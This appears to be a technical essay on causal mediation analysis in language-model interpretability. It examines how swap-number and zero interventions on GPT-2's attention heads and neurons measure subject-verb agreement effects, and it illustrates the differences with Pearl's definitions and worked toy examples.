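A head that accounts for half the change in ln y scores 52 times as high as one that accounts for a tenth. If ten heads each account for a tenth and their effects on ln y add up, their scores sum to 13.4, but swapping all ten together gives a score of 4,999. Zhang and Nanda avoid this problem by dividing the change in logit difference by the difference between the two unpatched runs. On their scale, a head that accounts for a tenth of that difference scores 0.1.

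Averaging over prompts can even reverse the order of two heads. Suppose one head carries 10% of the change on every prompt, and another carries 40% on one prompt in ten and nothing on the others. The first head has the larger average share (10% versus 4%) but the smaller average indirect effect (1.34 versus 2.92).

The scale also helps to explain why the effects in the gender experiments added up so well. If two heads each contribute half of a 1.25-fold change on the logarithmic scale, each has an effect of 0.118, and the sum of 0.236 is close to the total of 0.25. If they split a 5,000-fold change the same way, each has an effect of 69.7, and the sum of 139 is far below the total of 4,999. The heads are equally independent on the logarithmic scale in both cases. The close match for attention heads is therefore partly a result of small effects, and we shouldn't expect it for agreement.

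The results for neurons are similar. In GPT-2 Small, the indirect effects of individual neurons summed to 4.0, while swapping all the neurons together gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects. They may, but a gap this large can also arise without any interaction on the logarithmic scale. If 1,000 neurons each multiplied y by 1.005, their separate effects would sum to 5 and their joint effect would be about 146.

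### Attention weights, value vectors or both

Swapping a head's attention weights and swapping its output can give very different scores. Write aⱼ and vⱼ for the attention weights and value vectors on the original prompt, and aⱼ′ and vⱼ′ for those on the swapped prompt. Before the final projection, the head computes Σ aⱼvⱼ on the original prompt. A researcher can replace this with any of three sums:

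- Σ aⱼ′vⱼ, which combines new weights with old value vectors. Vig and colleagues did this.
- Σ aⱼ′vⱼ′, with new weights and new value vectors. This amounts to swapping the head output, which Zhang and Nanda did at every word position.
- Σ aⱼvⱼ′, with old weights and new value vectors.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) makes a similar distinction between routing (where attention goes) and payload (the content it carries). It studies attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention. It tests the payload by replacing the sink's value vector while keeping the attention weights. It tests the routing by setting the weight on the sink to zero and rescaling the other weights.

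The full change in what the head computes has a part for each kind of swap and a part that neither captures alone:

Σ aⱼ′vⱼ′ − Σ aⱼvⱼ = Σ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)vⱼ + Σ aⱼ(vⱼ′ − vⱼ) + Σ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)(vⱼ′ − vⱼ)

Swapping only the weights gives the part with (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)vⱼ, and swapping only the value vectors gives the part with aⱼ(vⱼ′ − vⱼ). The last part appears only when both change.

Three imaginary heads at the last word of "The mother behind the cars" illustrate what this means for subject-verb agreement. A single number represents what each head writes about the subject, with negative numbers favouring the singular verb and positive numbers the plural. For heads A and B, the subject's value vector contributes −1 if the subject is singular and +1 if it is plural, and the other words contribute nothing.

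- Head A gives the subject a weight of 0.7 on both prompts.
- Head B gives it 0.2 when it is singular and 0.7 when it is plural.
- Head C has value vectors that don't change. The first word always contributes −1 and the subject always contributes +1. The head gives 0.8 to the first word and 0.2 to the subject when the subject is singular, and the reverse when it is plural.

| Head | Original | New weights, old values | New weights, new values | Old weights, new values |
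|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| C | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Head A passes on the subject's number in the obvious way, by attending to the subject and copying its number. Its attention weights stay the same when the number changes, so swapping only the weights gives it a score of zero. Head B gets a negative score because the new weights draw more from a value vector that is still singular. This makes the model favour the singular verb more strongly, even though the head's real output on the swapped prompt favours the plural. Only head C, which encodes number in the weights themselves, gets full credit.

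This was much less of a problem in the gender experiments because the changed word, "she" or "he", came last in the prompt. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so "nurse", "farmer" and every other earlier word have the same value vectors in both prompts, and only the pronoun's value vector changes. Swapping the weights therefore captures any change in how much the head draws from "nurse" and "farmer", which is what Vig and colleagues wanted to study. In an agreement prompt like "The mother behind the cars", the changed word, "mother", comes early and is the word whose content the model has to move. Its value vector changes, and those of all the words after it may change too.

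### What Finlayson and colleagues replaced

Finlayson and colleagues do not make clear which of these swaps they made. They define the indirect effect for a model component in general, illustrate it with a neuron, and refer only to the "value" of an attention head. Two details suggest that they swapped attention weights, though neither is conclusive. They follow the approach of Vig and colleagues, who did so, and they relate their results for heads to an earlier study of attention weights and syntax. Readers who need a definite answer can check the code, which is public in the GitHub repository lm-intervention, named in the paper's first footnote.

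The paper also doesn't specify the word positions at which the head's value was replaced. This made no difference in the gender experiments, since the two prompts were identical before the pronoun, and it makes none for agreement prompts that end with the subject, such as "The athlete". But in "The mother behind the cars", the head's value may change at "mother" and at each of the three words that follow. If a researcher replaced it only at "cars", the score would miss a head that copies the subject's number to "behind" for a later head to use.

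These details affect what a low score means. Finlayson and colleagues write that attention heads "seem robust to swapping the number of the subject". If they replaced head outputs at every position, this result suggests that no single head carries much of the effect of the subject's number. If they replaced only attention weights, the result suggests that changes in where a head attends carry little of that effect, and a head like A could still carry the number to the verb.

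## The zero intervention on an attention head

The swap-number intervention gives a score of zero to any head whose value doesn't change with the subject's number, even if the model can't predict the right verb without that head. When Finlayson and colleagues found that heads seemed robust to the swap, they added a second test that doesn't require such a change, in which they kept the original prompt and set the head's value to zero.

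### The procedure

For each head, the test compares two runs on the same prompt:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the agreement ratio y.
2. Run it on the same prompt again, overwrite the head's value with zeros, let the later layers respond, and record y again.

For the prompt "The mother behind the cars", y is p(approve) / p(approves). If y is 0.020 in the first run and 0.030 in the second, it has risen by half, so the score is 0.5. "Approves" is still more likely, but by about 33 to 1 instead of 50 to 1, so the head was favouring the correct verb on this prompt. If y had fallen to 0.015, the score would be −0.25, and the head would have been favouring the wrong verb.

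Finlayson and colleagues describe this test only in words. In the form of their formula for the indirect effect, a head's zeroing score S₀ is:

S₀(z) = E_{u,v} [ y_{null, z=0}(u, v) / y_null(u, v) − 1 ]

The only change from the earlier formula is that a zero replaces the value from the swapped prompt. One unmodified run serves for every head, so GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, needs 145 runs per prompt.

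Later layers receive a running representation that lacks only this head's term. The score therefore includes the loss of anything those layers would have computed from the head's output, minus any compensation they provide.

### Zero weights and zero output

Zeroing has the same result whether a researcher zeroes the attention weights, the value vectors or the head output. The head output is a sum of the value vectors weighted by attention, so it is zero if all the weights or all the value vectors are zero. The result of a swap, however, depends on which of the three is replaced, and Finlayson and colleagues don't make clear which "value" of the head they replaced. The zero results are therefore easier to interpret than the swap results.

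The researcher has to zero the weights after the softmax, because the weights a softmax returns always sum to 1 and so can't all be zero. Zeroing the scores that go into the softmax would make the weights equal instead. At the last of five tokens, each weight would be 0.2, and the head would output a transformed average of the five value vectors.

Zeroing a head also removes its bias, a fixed vector that GPT-2 adds to every value vector in the head. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the bias always adds the same vector to the head's output. Moving this constant out of the head and adding it directly to the layer's output would not change the intact model's behavior, but zeroing the head would then leave the constant in place. Zeroing the same head in two equivalent versions of a model can therefore give different scores.

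The choice of word positions matters more for the zero intervention than for the swap. In "The athlete", a head has the same value at "The" whether the subject is singular or plural, so swapping its value there changes nothing. Zeroing its value there removes the head's output at "The", which later heads may depend on when they process "athlete". Finlayson and colleagues don't specify the positions here either.

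### What the score measures

The zeroing score measures how much the agreement ratio on a prompt changes when the head's output is set to zero. The calculation uses only one prompt, so it doesn't separate information about number from everything else the head contributes. A head can also get a high score if it encodes that a verb is due, or if it supplies general information about the sentence that later layers need.

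A head can get a positive average score without responding to the subject. For example, a head might always raise the odds of the plural verb by half. On a singular prompt, the plural verb is wrong, so zeroing the head divides y by 1.5 and the score is −0.33. On a plural prompt, the singular verb is wrong, so zeroing the head multiplies y by 1.5 and the score is 0.5. The average is about 0.08, because multiplying y by 1.5 produces a larger relative change than dividing it by 1.5.

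A score of a given size also means something different for zeroing than for swapping. If y is 0.02 and an intervention makes the two verb forms equally probable, y rises to 1 and the score is 49. This means that the model has lost its whole preference for the right verb on this prompt if the head was set to zero, but that it is partway to preferring the other verb if the head's value was swapped. In the earlier example, swapping the subject itself raised y from 0.02 to 100, a score of 4,999.

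For the same reason, the same damage to agreement can produce different scores. When removing a head makes the two forms equally likely, the head scores 49 if y was 0.02 and 99 if y was 0.01. Prompts on which the model was most confident before the intervention can therefore dominate the average.

### Head pruning

Researchers were setting heads to zero before 2021, mostly to find out how many heads a model needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads from trained models and found that many made no significant difference to performance. They could reduce some layers to a single head. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues trained a translation model to switch off unneeded heads. For English to Russian, they removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and lost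 only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality.

These studies measured how well a model did its whole job, so it made sense to remove everything a head contributed. If translation is just as good without a head, the head is unnecessary. Finlayson and colleagues wanted to know which heads help with one aspect of grammar. A high score is harder to interpret for that purpose, because the model may need the head to process the sentence at all. A low score is more informative, at least about that head alone, because it shows that the model can choose the right verb about as well without it.

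### The name "controlled indirect effect"

Finlayson and colleagues write that the zero intervention can be interpreted as the controlled indirect effect from Pearl's 2001 paper. But Pearl defines no such effect, because no variable can be held fixed to block the direct path. He often shortens "natural indirect effect" to "indirect effect" because there is no controlled version to confuse it with. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* also notes that the controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart.

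In Pearl's notation, with x* for the original prompt and Z(x*) for the head's value on it, the zero intervention measures:

Y(x*, 0) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

(Finlayson and colleagues then divide this by Y(x*), as they do with the indirect effect.) The researcher sets the mediator to zero in the first term and leaves it at its natural value in the second. The cause is x* in both terms, so the formula measures the mediator's effect on the outcome, not a direct or indirect effect of the cause. In the aspirin example, it corresponds to taking aspirin away from patients who are not on the drug. This could show that aspirin keeps them well, but it wouldn't show what the drug does.

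Pearl warns against a similar confusion in his drug example. Setting headaches to zero would remove the headaches people get for other reasons as well as those the drug causes. The zero intervention likewise removes a head's entire output, including the part that doesn't depend on the subject's number.

Pearl suggests at the end of the paper that fixing a mechanism's output is less fundamental to causation than choosing the signals that drive it. Zeroing a head fixes its output. The swap-number intervention gives the head the output it produces for a different subject, so it is closer to choosing the signals that drive the head.

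Pearl does define a controlled direct effect, and one can compute it with the head at zero:

CDE₀ = Y(x, 0) − Y(x*, 0)

Here the head's output is zero in both runs, and the subject changes between them. This comparison measures how strongly the rest of the model responds to the subject's number without the head's output. It requires the swapped prompt, which the zero intervention does not use. The table below shows the four runs.

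| | Head as it is | Head at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Y(x*) | Y(x*, 0) |
| Swapped prompt | Y(x) | Y(x, 0) |

The total effect is the difference between the two entries in the left column, and CDE₀ is the difference between the two in the right column. Both compare one row with the other, as any effect of the subject must. The zero intervention instead compares the two entries in the top row.

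### The portion eliminated

Although the zero intervention isn't an indirect effect, doing it on both prompts gives a quantity that epidemiologists use. They call the total effect minus the controlled direct effect the "portion eliminated", because it is the part of the total effect that would disappear if one fixed the mediator. With the mediator at zero, it is:

TE − CDE₀ = [Y(x) − Y(x*)] − [Y(x, 0) − Y(x*, 0)]

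Rearranging the four terms gives:

TE − CDE₀ = [Y(x) − Y(x, 0)] − [Y(x*) − Y(x*, 0)]

The first bracket is the head's contribution on the swapped prompt, measured by zeroing the head there, and the second is its contribution on the original prompt, measured the same way. The portion eliminated is the difference between them. If a head contributes the same amount on both prompts, zeroing it eliminates none of the subject's effect, however large that amount is.

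A medical analogy shows why one prompt isn't enough. A patient takes an aspirin every day, whether or not they also take a certain drug. The drug works only with aspirin, and aspirin does nothing by itself.

| | Usual aspirin | No aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | stays ill | stays ill |
| Drug | recovers | stays ill |

Taking the aspirin away from the untreated patient changes nothing, so the equivalent of the zero intervention gives a score of zero. Taking it away from the treated patient prevents recovery. The drug's total effect is 1 and its effect without aspirin, CDE₀, is 0, so the portion eliminated is 1. A test on the untreated patient alone would not show that the drug's whole effect depends on the aspirin.

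The formula looks different for Finlayson and colleagues' relative changes, since y on the swapped prompt is the reciprocal of the ratio one would get by starting from that prompt. If CDE₀ is also a relative change, the result is:

(1 + TE) / (1 + CDE₀) = (1 + S₀ on the singular prompt) × (1 + S₀ on the plural prompt)

In the earlier pair of prompts, y is 0.02 for the singular subject and 0.01 for the plural one. If zeroing a head raises these to 0.03 and 0.02, the zeroing scores are 0.5 and 1, so the right-hand side is 1.5 × 2 = 3. Swapping the subject still changes y by a factor of 5,000 when the head is in place. When the head is zeroed, the factor is 1 / (0.03 × 0.02), or about 1,667, so zeroing the head cuts the subject's effect to a third.

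The difference between the two contributions becomes a product of two scores because each score is measured relative to the correct verb for its own prompt. A head that supports the singular verb on one prompt and the plural verb on the other has a positive score on both. The head that always favours the plural verb has scores of −0.33 and 0.5. These give 0.67 × 1.5 = 1, so removing the head does not reduce the subject's effect.

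Zeroing a head on matched singular and plural prompts and averaging the change in ln y gives exactly half of the portion eliminated on the logarithmic scale. This is a point in favour of Finlayson and colleagues' interpretation, because the average measures something about the effect of the subject's number, even though neither score does by itself. Their averages only approximate this half, because they average relative changes instead of changes in ln y. The approximation also requires a balance of singular and plural subjects, and their paper doesn't give the number of each among the 300 prompts for each structure.

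### What the portion eliminated contains

Treating the portion eliminated as an indirect effect would be a mistake, even with both prompts. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* argues that when the cause and the mediator interact, the result of the subtraction no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation.

That may be too strong. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a way of splitting the total effect into four parts, which gives the subtraction a meaning even when there is an interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a version that works for a mediator with any number of values and any choice of reference level. This is useful here because a head's output is a list of numbers, rather than simply present or absent. With zero as the reference level, the parts are:

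| Part | Formula | In the agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(x, 0) − Y(x*, 0) | The subject's effect with the head at zero |
| Reference interaction | [Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)] − [Y(x, 0) − Y(x*, 0)] | How much that effect grows when the head writes what it writes on the original prompt |
| Mediated interaction | [Y(x) − Y(x*, Z(x))] − [Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)] | How much it grows again when the head writes what it writes on the swapped prompt |
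| Pure indirect effect | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*) | The swap-number intervention |

The four parts sum to the total effect, so the portion eliminated is the sum of the last three, which are the swap-number effect and two kinds of interaction. The subtraction therefore has a broad causal meaning. It gives the part of the subject's effect that involves the head in any way, either because the effect passes through the head or because it depends on the head being present.

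The reference interaction is the part most likely to mislead someone looking for heads that carry number. Suppose that other heads carry the subject's number, but later layers can't use it well without the head that signals that a verb is due. Zeroing that head might raise y to 0.1 on both the singular and the plural prompt. Swapping the subject would then change y by a factor of 100 instead of 5,000. The head writes the same thing on both prompts, so its pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction are both zero, and the whole loss is reference interaction. The model needs this head to use the subject's number, although no information about number passes through it.

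If the head happens to write nothing on the original prompt, Z(x*) is zero and the reference interaction vanishes. The portion eliminated is then the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction, which together make up what Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect. In that case, everything that zeroing eliminates does pass through the head. (The zero intervention on the original prompt would also score exactly zero, since there would be nothing to remove.)

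Epidemiologists have to distinguish these quantities when they give practical advice. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* points out that even if half of an exposure's effect is a natural indirect effect through some mediator, blocking the mediator would not necessarily prevent half of the harm. It argues that controlled direct effects suit policy questions better, such as how hormone therapy would affect the risk of breast cancer if every woman had a screening mammogram. The corresponding question for a language model is how well it would track the subject's number if a given head were switched off, which CDE₀ measures and a swap-number score does not.

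### The controlled mediated effect

The best defence of Finlayson and colleagues' name comes from a different convention. Morrison (2024), in *L16*, a University of Michigan lecture on mediation, gives both the controlled and the natural direct effect an indirect counterpart. The counterpart of the controlled direct effect is the "controlled mediated effect", which is the effect of changing the mediator while holding the cause at one value. In Pearl's notation, for a mediator that is either 0 or 1, it is:

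CME = Y(x*, 1) − Y(x*, 0)

The zero intervention holds the prompt fixed and changes the head, so its effect closely resembles the controlled mediated effect. Morrison discusses that effect under the heading of indirect effects. By this convention, "controlled indirect effect" is a reasonable description of what Finlayson and colleagues measured, but attributing the term to Pearl is still wrong.

However, the controlled mediated effect covers only the second step of an indirect path, from the mediator to the outcome. Morrison uses a linear model in which the cause changes the mediator by β₁ and each unit of the mediator changes the outcome by β₂. The natural indirect effect is then β₁β₂, while the controlled mediated effect is β₂. If a drug makes patients take half a tablet more aspirin, and each tablet adds 3 points to a health score, the natural indirect effect is 1.5 points and the controlled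 mediated effect is 3. If the drug doesn't change how much aspirin they take, the natural indirect effect is 0 but the controlled mediated effect is still 3.

An attention head lies on a path from the subject to the verb. The swap-number intervention tests both steps of this path together, since the subject must change the head and the head must change the verb. The zero intervention tests only whether the head affects the verb, so a head can have a high zeroing score even if it ignores the subject's number.

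The match with Morrison's definition isn't exact either. In the controlled mediated effect, the researcher chooses both values of the mediator, and they are the same for everybody. In the zero intervention, one value is always zero, but the other is whatever the head writes on that prompt. This hardly matters for a single prompt, where one can treat the head's actual value as the chosen one, but it matters for averages. If one patient takes two tablets a day and another takes none, the controlled mediated effect of one tablet is 3 points for each of them. Taking away their aspirin makes a difference of 6 points for the first patient and none for the second. The average zeroing score likewise depends on both how much the head writes on each prompt and how sensitive the model is to it. To measure a controlled mediated effect in the strict sense, a researcher would have to pick one fixed output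 for the head, insert it on every prompt, and compare the result with the result of zeroing the head.

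## What the two interventions found in GPT-2 Small

Finlayson and colleagues report their results for attention heads in an appendix. The body of the paper is about neurons, partly because the results for heads were inconsistent under the swap-number intervention. The appendix covers only GPT-2 Small and a sample of the sentence structures. It shows the average scores as heat maps and describes the main patterns in words, but has no table of values.

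### Heads under the swap-number intervention

The scores showed no consistent trend across structures, except that most of the effect, both positive and negative, came from heads in the upper-middle layers. Two heads stood out:

- Head 10-9 had negative scores in most structures where other words separate the subject from the verb. The exception was a relative clause with a plural noun, as in "The farmer that the parents love". When the subject was next to the verb, the head had no strong effect.
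- Head 11-11 had the most consistently positive scores, but they were usually small.

Head 10-9's negative scores may mean that it counteracts other heads. If Finlayson and colleagues swapped only attention weights, the scores may instead be an artefact of that method.

Most heads had positive scores in one structure, a relative clause that follows a plural noun ("The friends that the lawyer"). In the other structures, the scores were split fairly evenly between positive and negative. The scores summed to nearly zero for most structures, and many of the sums were slightly negative. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the scores "may simply be noise".

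GPT-2 gives the same probabilities every time it runs on the same prompt, so the only noise here is variation between prompts. With 300 prompts per structure, an average is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level if it is more than about 0.11 standard deviations from zero. The appendix doesn't give the standard deviations, so readers can't apply this test to head 10-9 or any other head.

Consistency across structures is also limited evidence, because some of the 144 heads will be consistent by chance. Counting singular and plural attractors separately, there are six conditions in which words separate the subject from the verb. If each score were independently as likely to be negative as positive, a given head would have an 11% chance of being negative in at least five of the six, and about 16 of the 144 heads would meet that standard. The better reason to take head 10-9 seriously is that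 its effect was strong in separated structures but not in adjacent ones.

Head 11-11's small positive scores could also come from averaging relative changes in y, which can make a head whose effect has no consistent direction look slightly positive in every structure. Averaging can't produce a false negative score in this way, because the relative change in y is never smaller than the change in ln y. If the average relative change is negative, the average change in ln y must be negative too. Head 10-9's negative scores therefore reflect a real average shift towards the original verb, at least on the prompts tested.

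Heads can carry the subject's number even when their scores sum to nearly zero. In "The athlete", the subject is the last word of the prompt, so the model already has the number at the position where it predicts the next word, and low scores for heads are unsurprising. In "The kids gently", at least one head must carry the number from "kids" to "gently". Swapping the subject in sentences like this multiplies y by thousands on average. If the heads' separate scores still add up to about zero, swapping one head at a time has not detected the route the number takes.

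### Neurons under the same intervention

The swap-number intervention gave much clearer results for neurons. For each layer, Finlayson and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the highest indirect effects, which is about 38 of the 768 in GPT-2 Small, and compared their effects across layers. They found two patterns:

- When the subject was next to the verb, the effects kept rising towards the top layer.
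- When anything separated the two, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again, more noticeably, in the upper-middle layers. They then fell sharply and reached zero at the top.

A single adverb was enough to produce the second pattern. The peaks were also lower than in the adjacent structures, which may mean that fewer neurons hold agreement information when other words separate the subject and verb. Including or leaving out "that" in relative clauses made no significant difference.

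Choosing the neurons with the highest scores guarantees a fairly high average, even if the scores are mostly noise. But when Finlayson and colleagues averaged over all neurons, they found the same pattern across layers, with smaller effects. In GPT-2 with random weights, the effects had a tiny peak at layer 0 and stayed close to zero in higher layers. The pattern also held across the five sizes of GPT-2 they tested. In larger models, the highest effect in any layer was lower and the peaks were spread over more layers.

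They argue that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. Transformer-XL, which also reads from left to right, showed the same pattern. XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, did not. Its effects changed similarly from layer to layer in every structure and approached zero in the last layer.

The evidence for two mechanisms in GPT-2 depends on the word at which each neuron's value was replaced, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose the values were replaced only at the subject. In "The athlete", the model predicts the verb at the subject, so a neuron in the top layer there can affect the prediction directly. In "The kids gently", the model predicts the verb at "gently". A change at "kids" after the last attention layer can't reach "gently", so its effect must be zero. The fall to zero at the top would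 then follow from how a transformer works, and wouldn't by itself be evidence of a separate mechanism. The random-weights control doesn't rule this out, because the effect is close to zero in both structures when a model ignores the subject's number.

Similar structures also tended to share more of their top neurons in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. Finlayson and colleagues scored how similar each pair of structures should be, using features such as the number of words between subject and verb and whether there is a relative clause. They then compared these scores with how many top neurons each pair shared. Layer 21 matched their expectations best of all the layers, so selection partly explains the match. They report no comparable analysis for heads.

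### Heads under the zero intervention

Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results across structures, singular and plural attractors, and types of distractor. Head 0-10, in the bottom layer, had a strong effect in every case. The appendix also singles out head 2-8, but describes only where it attends, not how high it scored.

No single head in the uppermost layers had a strong effect, but the layers as a whole had consistently positive effects, sometimes nearly as large as those in the lower layers. Finlayson and colleagues did not find this pattern in sentences with adverbs. They suggest that the uppermost layers may contain more abstract information about sentence structure, distributed over many heads.

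That exception is hard to explain. Adverbs raised the total effect in GPT-2 Small, so the upper heads seem to matter least consistently in the sentences where the model distinguishes most strongly between singular and plural subjects. The exception also doesn't match the division that the neurons showed:

| Structure | Between subject and verb | Neurons, swap-number | Top-layer heads, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
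| Simple agreement; within a relative clause | nothing | rise to the top layer | consistently positive |
| Across one or two adverbs | adverbs | peak below the top, then fall to zero | not consistently positive |
| Across a prepositional phrase or relative clause | another noun | peak below the top, then fall to zero | consistently positive |

When the upper heads were zeroed, sentences with an intervening noun behaved like those with nothing in between. If the model had one mechanism for adjacent words and another for separated ones, we might expect zeroing these heads to divide the structures in the same way. The two columns come from different interventions on different components, so they don't contradict each other, but the zeroing result doesn't support the two-mechanism account.

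The prominence of layer 0 should be checked by zeroing heads in a model with random weights, a control the appendix doesn't report. This would show whether heads in layer 0 tend to have larger effects simply because every later layer builds on their output. Neuron effects peaked at layer 0 even in a model with random weights, though the values were perhaps too small to mean anything.

Different heads therefore stood out under the two interventions, 10-9 and 11-11 under one and 0-10 and 2-8 under the other. Finlayson and colleagues give no rank correlation between the two sets of scores, so it is unknown how much the full rankings of 144 heads disagree. They also give no confidence intervals or significance tests. They tested heads in only one size of GPT-2, so the paper doesn't show whether larger models have a counterpart to head 0-10. Their prompts, code and random seeds are public, so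 other researchers could calculate most of what is missing.

### Word position or grammatical role

Finlayson and colleagues think head 0-10's place in the bottom layer suggests that attention contributes lexical information to agreement, perhaps about which words tend to occur together, rather than information about sentence structure. They add that this would fit *Do attention heads in BERT track syntactic dependencies?* by Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), which found no straightforward connection between attention weights and syntax. However, BERT uses the words on both sides of each word, unlike GPT-2, and attention weights don't show what information a head outputs.

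The argument is sound about the head's input. A head in layer 0 receives only a vector for each token and a vector for its position, before any other head has combined information from different words. This input doesn't indicate that "mother" is the subject of "The mother behind the cars", except so far as the words and their positions suggest it. But the zeroing score also depends on how later layers use the head's output. If they use it to identify the subject, zeroing a head that supplies only lexical information would damage a structural computation in those layers.

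Finlayson and colleagues also looked at where the two lower heads attend. They report that head 0-10 always focuses on the second word of the prompt and head 2-8 on the fifth. They conclude that the lower layers' contribution may depend largely on where important words appear. Their templates make this hard to test, because the same positions tend to hold the same kinds of word:

| Prompt | Second word | Fifth word |
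|---|---|---|
| The athlete | subject | none |
| The friend the lawyers | attractor | none |
| The friend that the lawyers | attractor | subject, last word |
| The kids gently | subject | none |
| The father openly and deliberately | subject | adverb, last word |
| The mother behind the cars | subject | attractor, last word |
| The farmer the parents love | subject | other verb, last word |
| The farmer that the parents love | subject | attractor |

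The second word is the subject in six of these eight prompts and the first noun in all of them. The prompts therefore can't distinguish a head that attends to the second word from one that attends to the first noun or to the word after an initial "The". In the two prompts that begin "The friend", the second word is an attractor. If head 0-10 attends to "friend" there, as "always" implies, it isn't tracking the subject's grammatical role, though it could still carry the subject's number in the other six.

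The claim about head 2-8 is harder to assess. Three of the prompts have no fifth word, so the head must attend to something else in them. In four of the other five, the fifth word is also the last word, where the model predicts the verb, so a head that attends to the current word would look like one that attends to the fifth. Only "The farmer that the parents love" distinguishes the two. In "The friend that the lawyers", the fifth word is also the subject, so position, grammatical role and closeness to the verb all coincide.

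Later research suggests that both words and positions influence attention in the bottom layer. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used only GPT-2's weights to split its first-layer attention scores into terms that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. The position terms favour nearby tokens, which differs from a fixed preference for the second word. The token terms make some heads attend to pieces that belong together, such as "Liber" and "tarian".

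Kamoda and colleagues scored each head on how well its token term picks out such pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Head 0-10 scored 0.62, the seventh highest of the layer's 12 heads, while the best, head 0-7, scored 0.88. This only weakly supports the idea that head 0-10 responds to words that often occur together. But the test used pieces of words and names, and a head might do better with nouns and verbs.

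Head 0-10 also seems to behave differently outside these templates. On ordinary web text it attends strongly to the current word, and when that word is a repeated name, the head attends to the earlier occurrence. This suggests its focus on the second word isn't general.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) provides some independent support for the broader contrast between lower and upper layers. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into many features, each active on only a few inputs, and examined the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. In layers 0 to 3, these features mainly responded to single tokens or pairs of tokens, while layer 11 mostly made grammatical adjustments. The paper's list of notable heads includes none of the four that Finlayson and colleagues singled out. The paper also estimates that over 90% of the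 heads do at least two different things, so even a correct account of how head 0-10 contributes to agreement might describe only part of what it does.

A researcher could separate the subject's position from its role by moving it without changing its relation to the verb, such as by comparing "The athlete" with "Yesterday the athlete". Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, used prompts that put the subject elsewhere, such as "Alice" and "Surprisingly, Alice". The bottom-layer heads that mattered across all of these settings were 0-4 and 0-8, not 0-10. We would expect this if head 0-10 mattered in Finlayson and colleagues' results mainly because their subjects usually came second. But Africa inserted values from other prompts instead of zeros, so the different intervention could also explain the difference.

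## Why the two interventions can rank heads differently

Heads 0-10 and 2-8 stood out when Finlayson and colleagues set heads to zero, but not when they swapped the subject's number. A small worked model shows several ways this can happen. Its numbers are invented and don't describe GPT-2.

### A number head and a biased head

Suppose that each head adds some amount to the log odds of the right verb form. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the right form's probability divided by the wrong form's, or −ln y. Two of the heads, A and B, work as follows. (They are unrelated to the three imaginary heads used earlier to compare attention weights with value vectors.)

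- Head A carries the subject's number. It adds 1 to the log odds of the right form, whether the subject is singular or plural.
- Head B ignores the subject and always favours the singular verb by 2. This helps on singular prompts and does harm on plural ones.

The rest of the model adds 3 to the log odds of the right form on either prompt.

| | Singular prompt | Plural prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1 | +1 |
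| Head B | +2 | −2 |
| Rest of the model | +3 | +3 |
| Log odds of the right form | 6 | 2 |
| y | 0.0025 | 0.135 |

Swapping the subject has a total effect of e⁸ − 1, or about 2,980, which is within the range Finlayson and colleagues found when the subject and verb are adjacent.

On the singular prompt, head A adds 1 to the log odds of the singular verb. If we replace its value with the one from the plural prompt, it subtracts 1 instead. The log odds of the right form fall by 2, which multiplies y by e² = 7.39, so the swap score is 6.39. If we set head A to zero, the log odds fall by only 1, which multiplies y by e = 2.72, so the zeroing score is 1.72. The plural prompt gives the same two scores.

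Head B writes the same output on both prompts, so its swap score is 0. Setting that output to zero on the singular prompt lowers the right verb's logit by 2, for a score of 6.39. On the plural prompt, it lowers the wrong verb's logit by 2, which multiplies y by e⁻² = 0.14, for a score of −0.86. The mean zeroing score is 2.76.

The swap therefore ranks head A first, by 6.39 to 0, and zeroing ranks head B first, by 2.76 to 1.72.

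### The effect of averaging ratios

Head B no longer ranks first if effects are measured on a logarithmic scale. Zeroing it raises ln y by 2 on the singular prompt and lowers it by 2 on the plural prompt, for an average of 0. Zeroing head A raises ln y by 1 on both prompts, for an average of 1. Head B comes first only because Finlayson and colleagues average relative changes in y, which gives a rise in ln y more weight than an equal fall.

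For a head that always favours one verb form by b, the mean zeroing score over a singular and a plural prompt is:

(e^b + e^−b) / 2 − 1

The mean score is positive whichever form the head favours. GPT-2 Medium as a whole leans towards plural verbs, and head B would have the same mean score of 2.76 if it did too. The score grows quickly with the strength of the bias, from 0.13 for a bias of 0.5 to 0.54 for 1 and 9.07 for 3. A head with a constant bias outranks head A only if the bias exceeds about 1.66, so this is mainly a problem with strongly biased heads.

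Head B's mean score also depends on the mix of prompts, and is positive if more than about 12% of the subjects are singular. Taking logarithms doesn't remove this dependence, because the changes for singular and plural subjects cancel only if there are equally many of each. With 60% singular subjects, zeroing head B would raise ln y by 0.4 on average.

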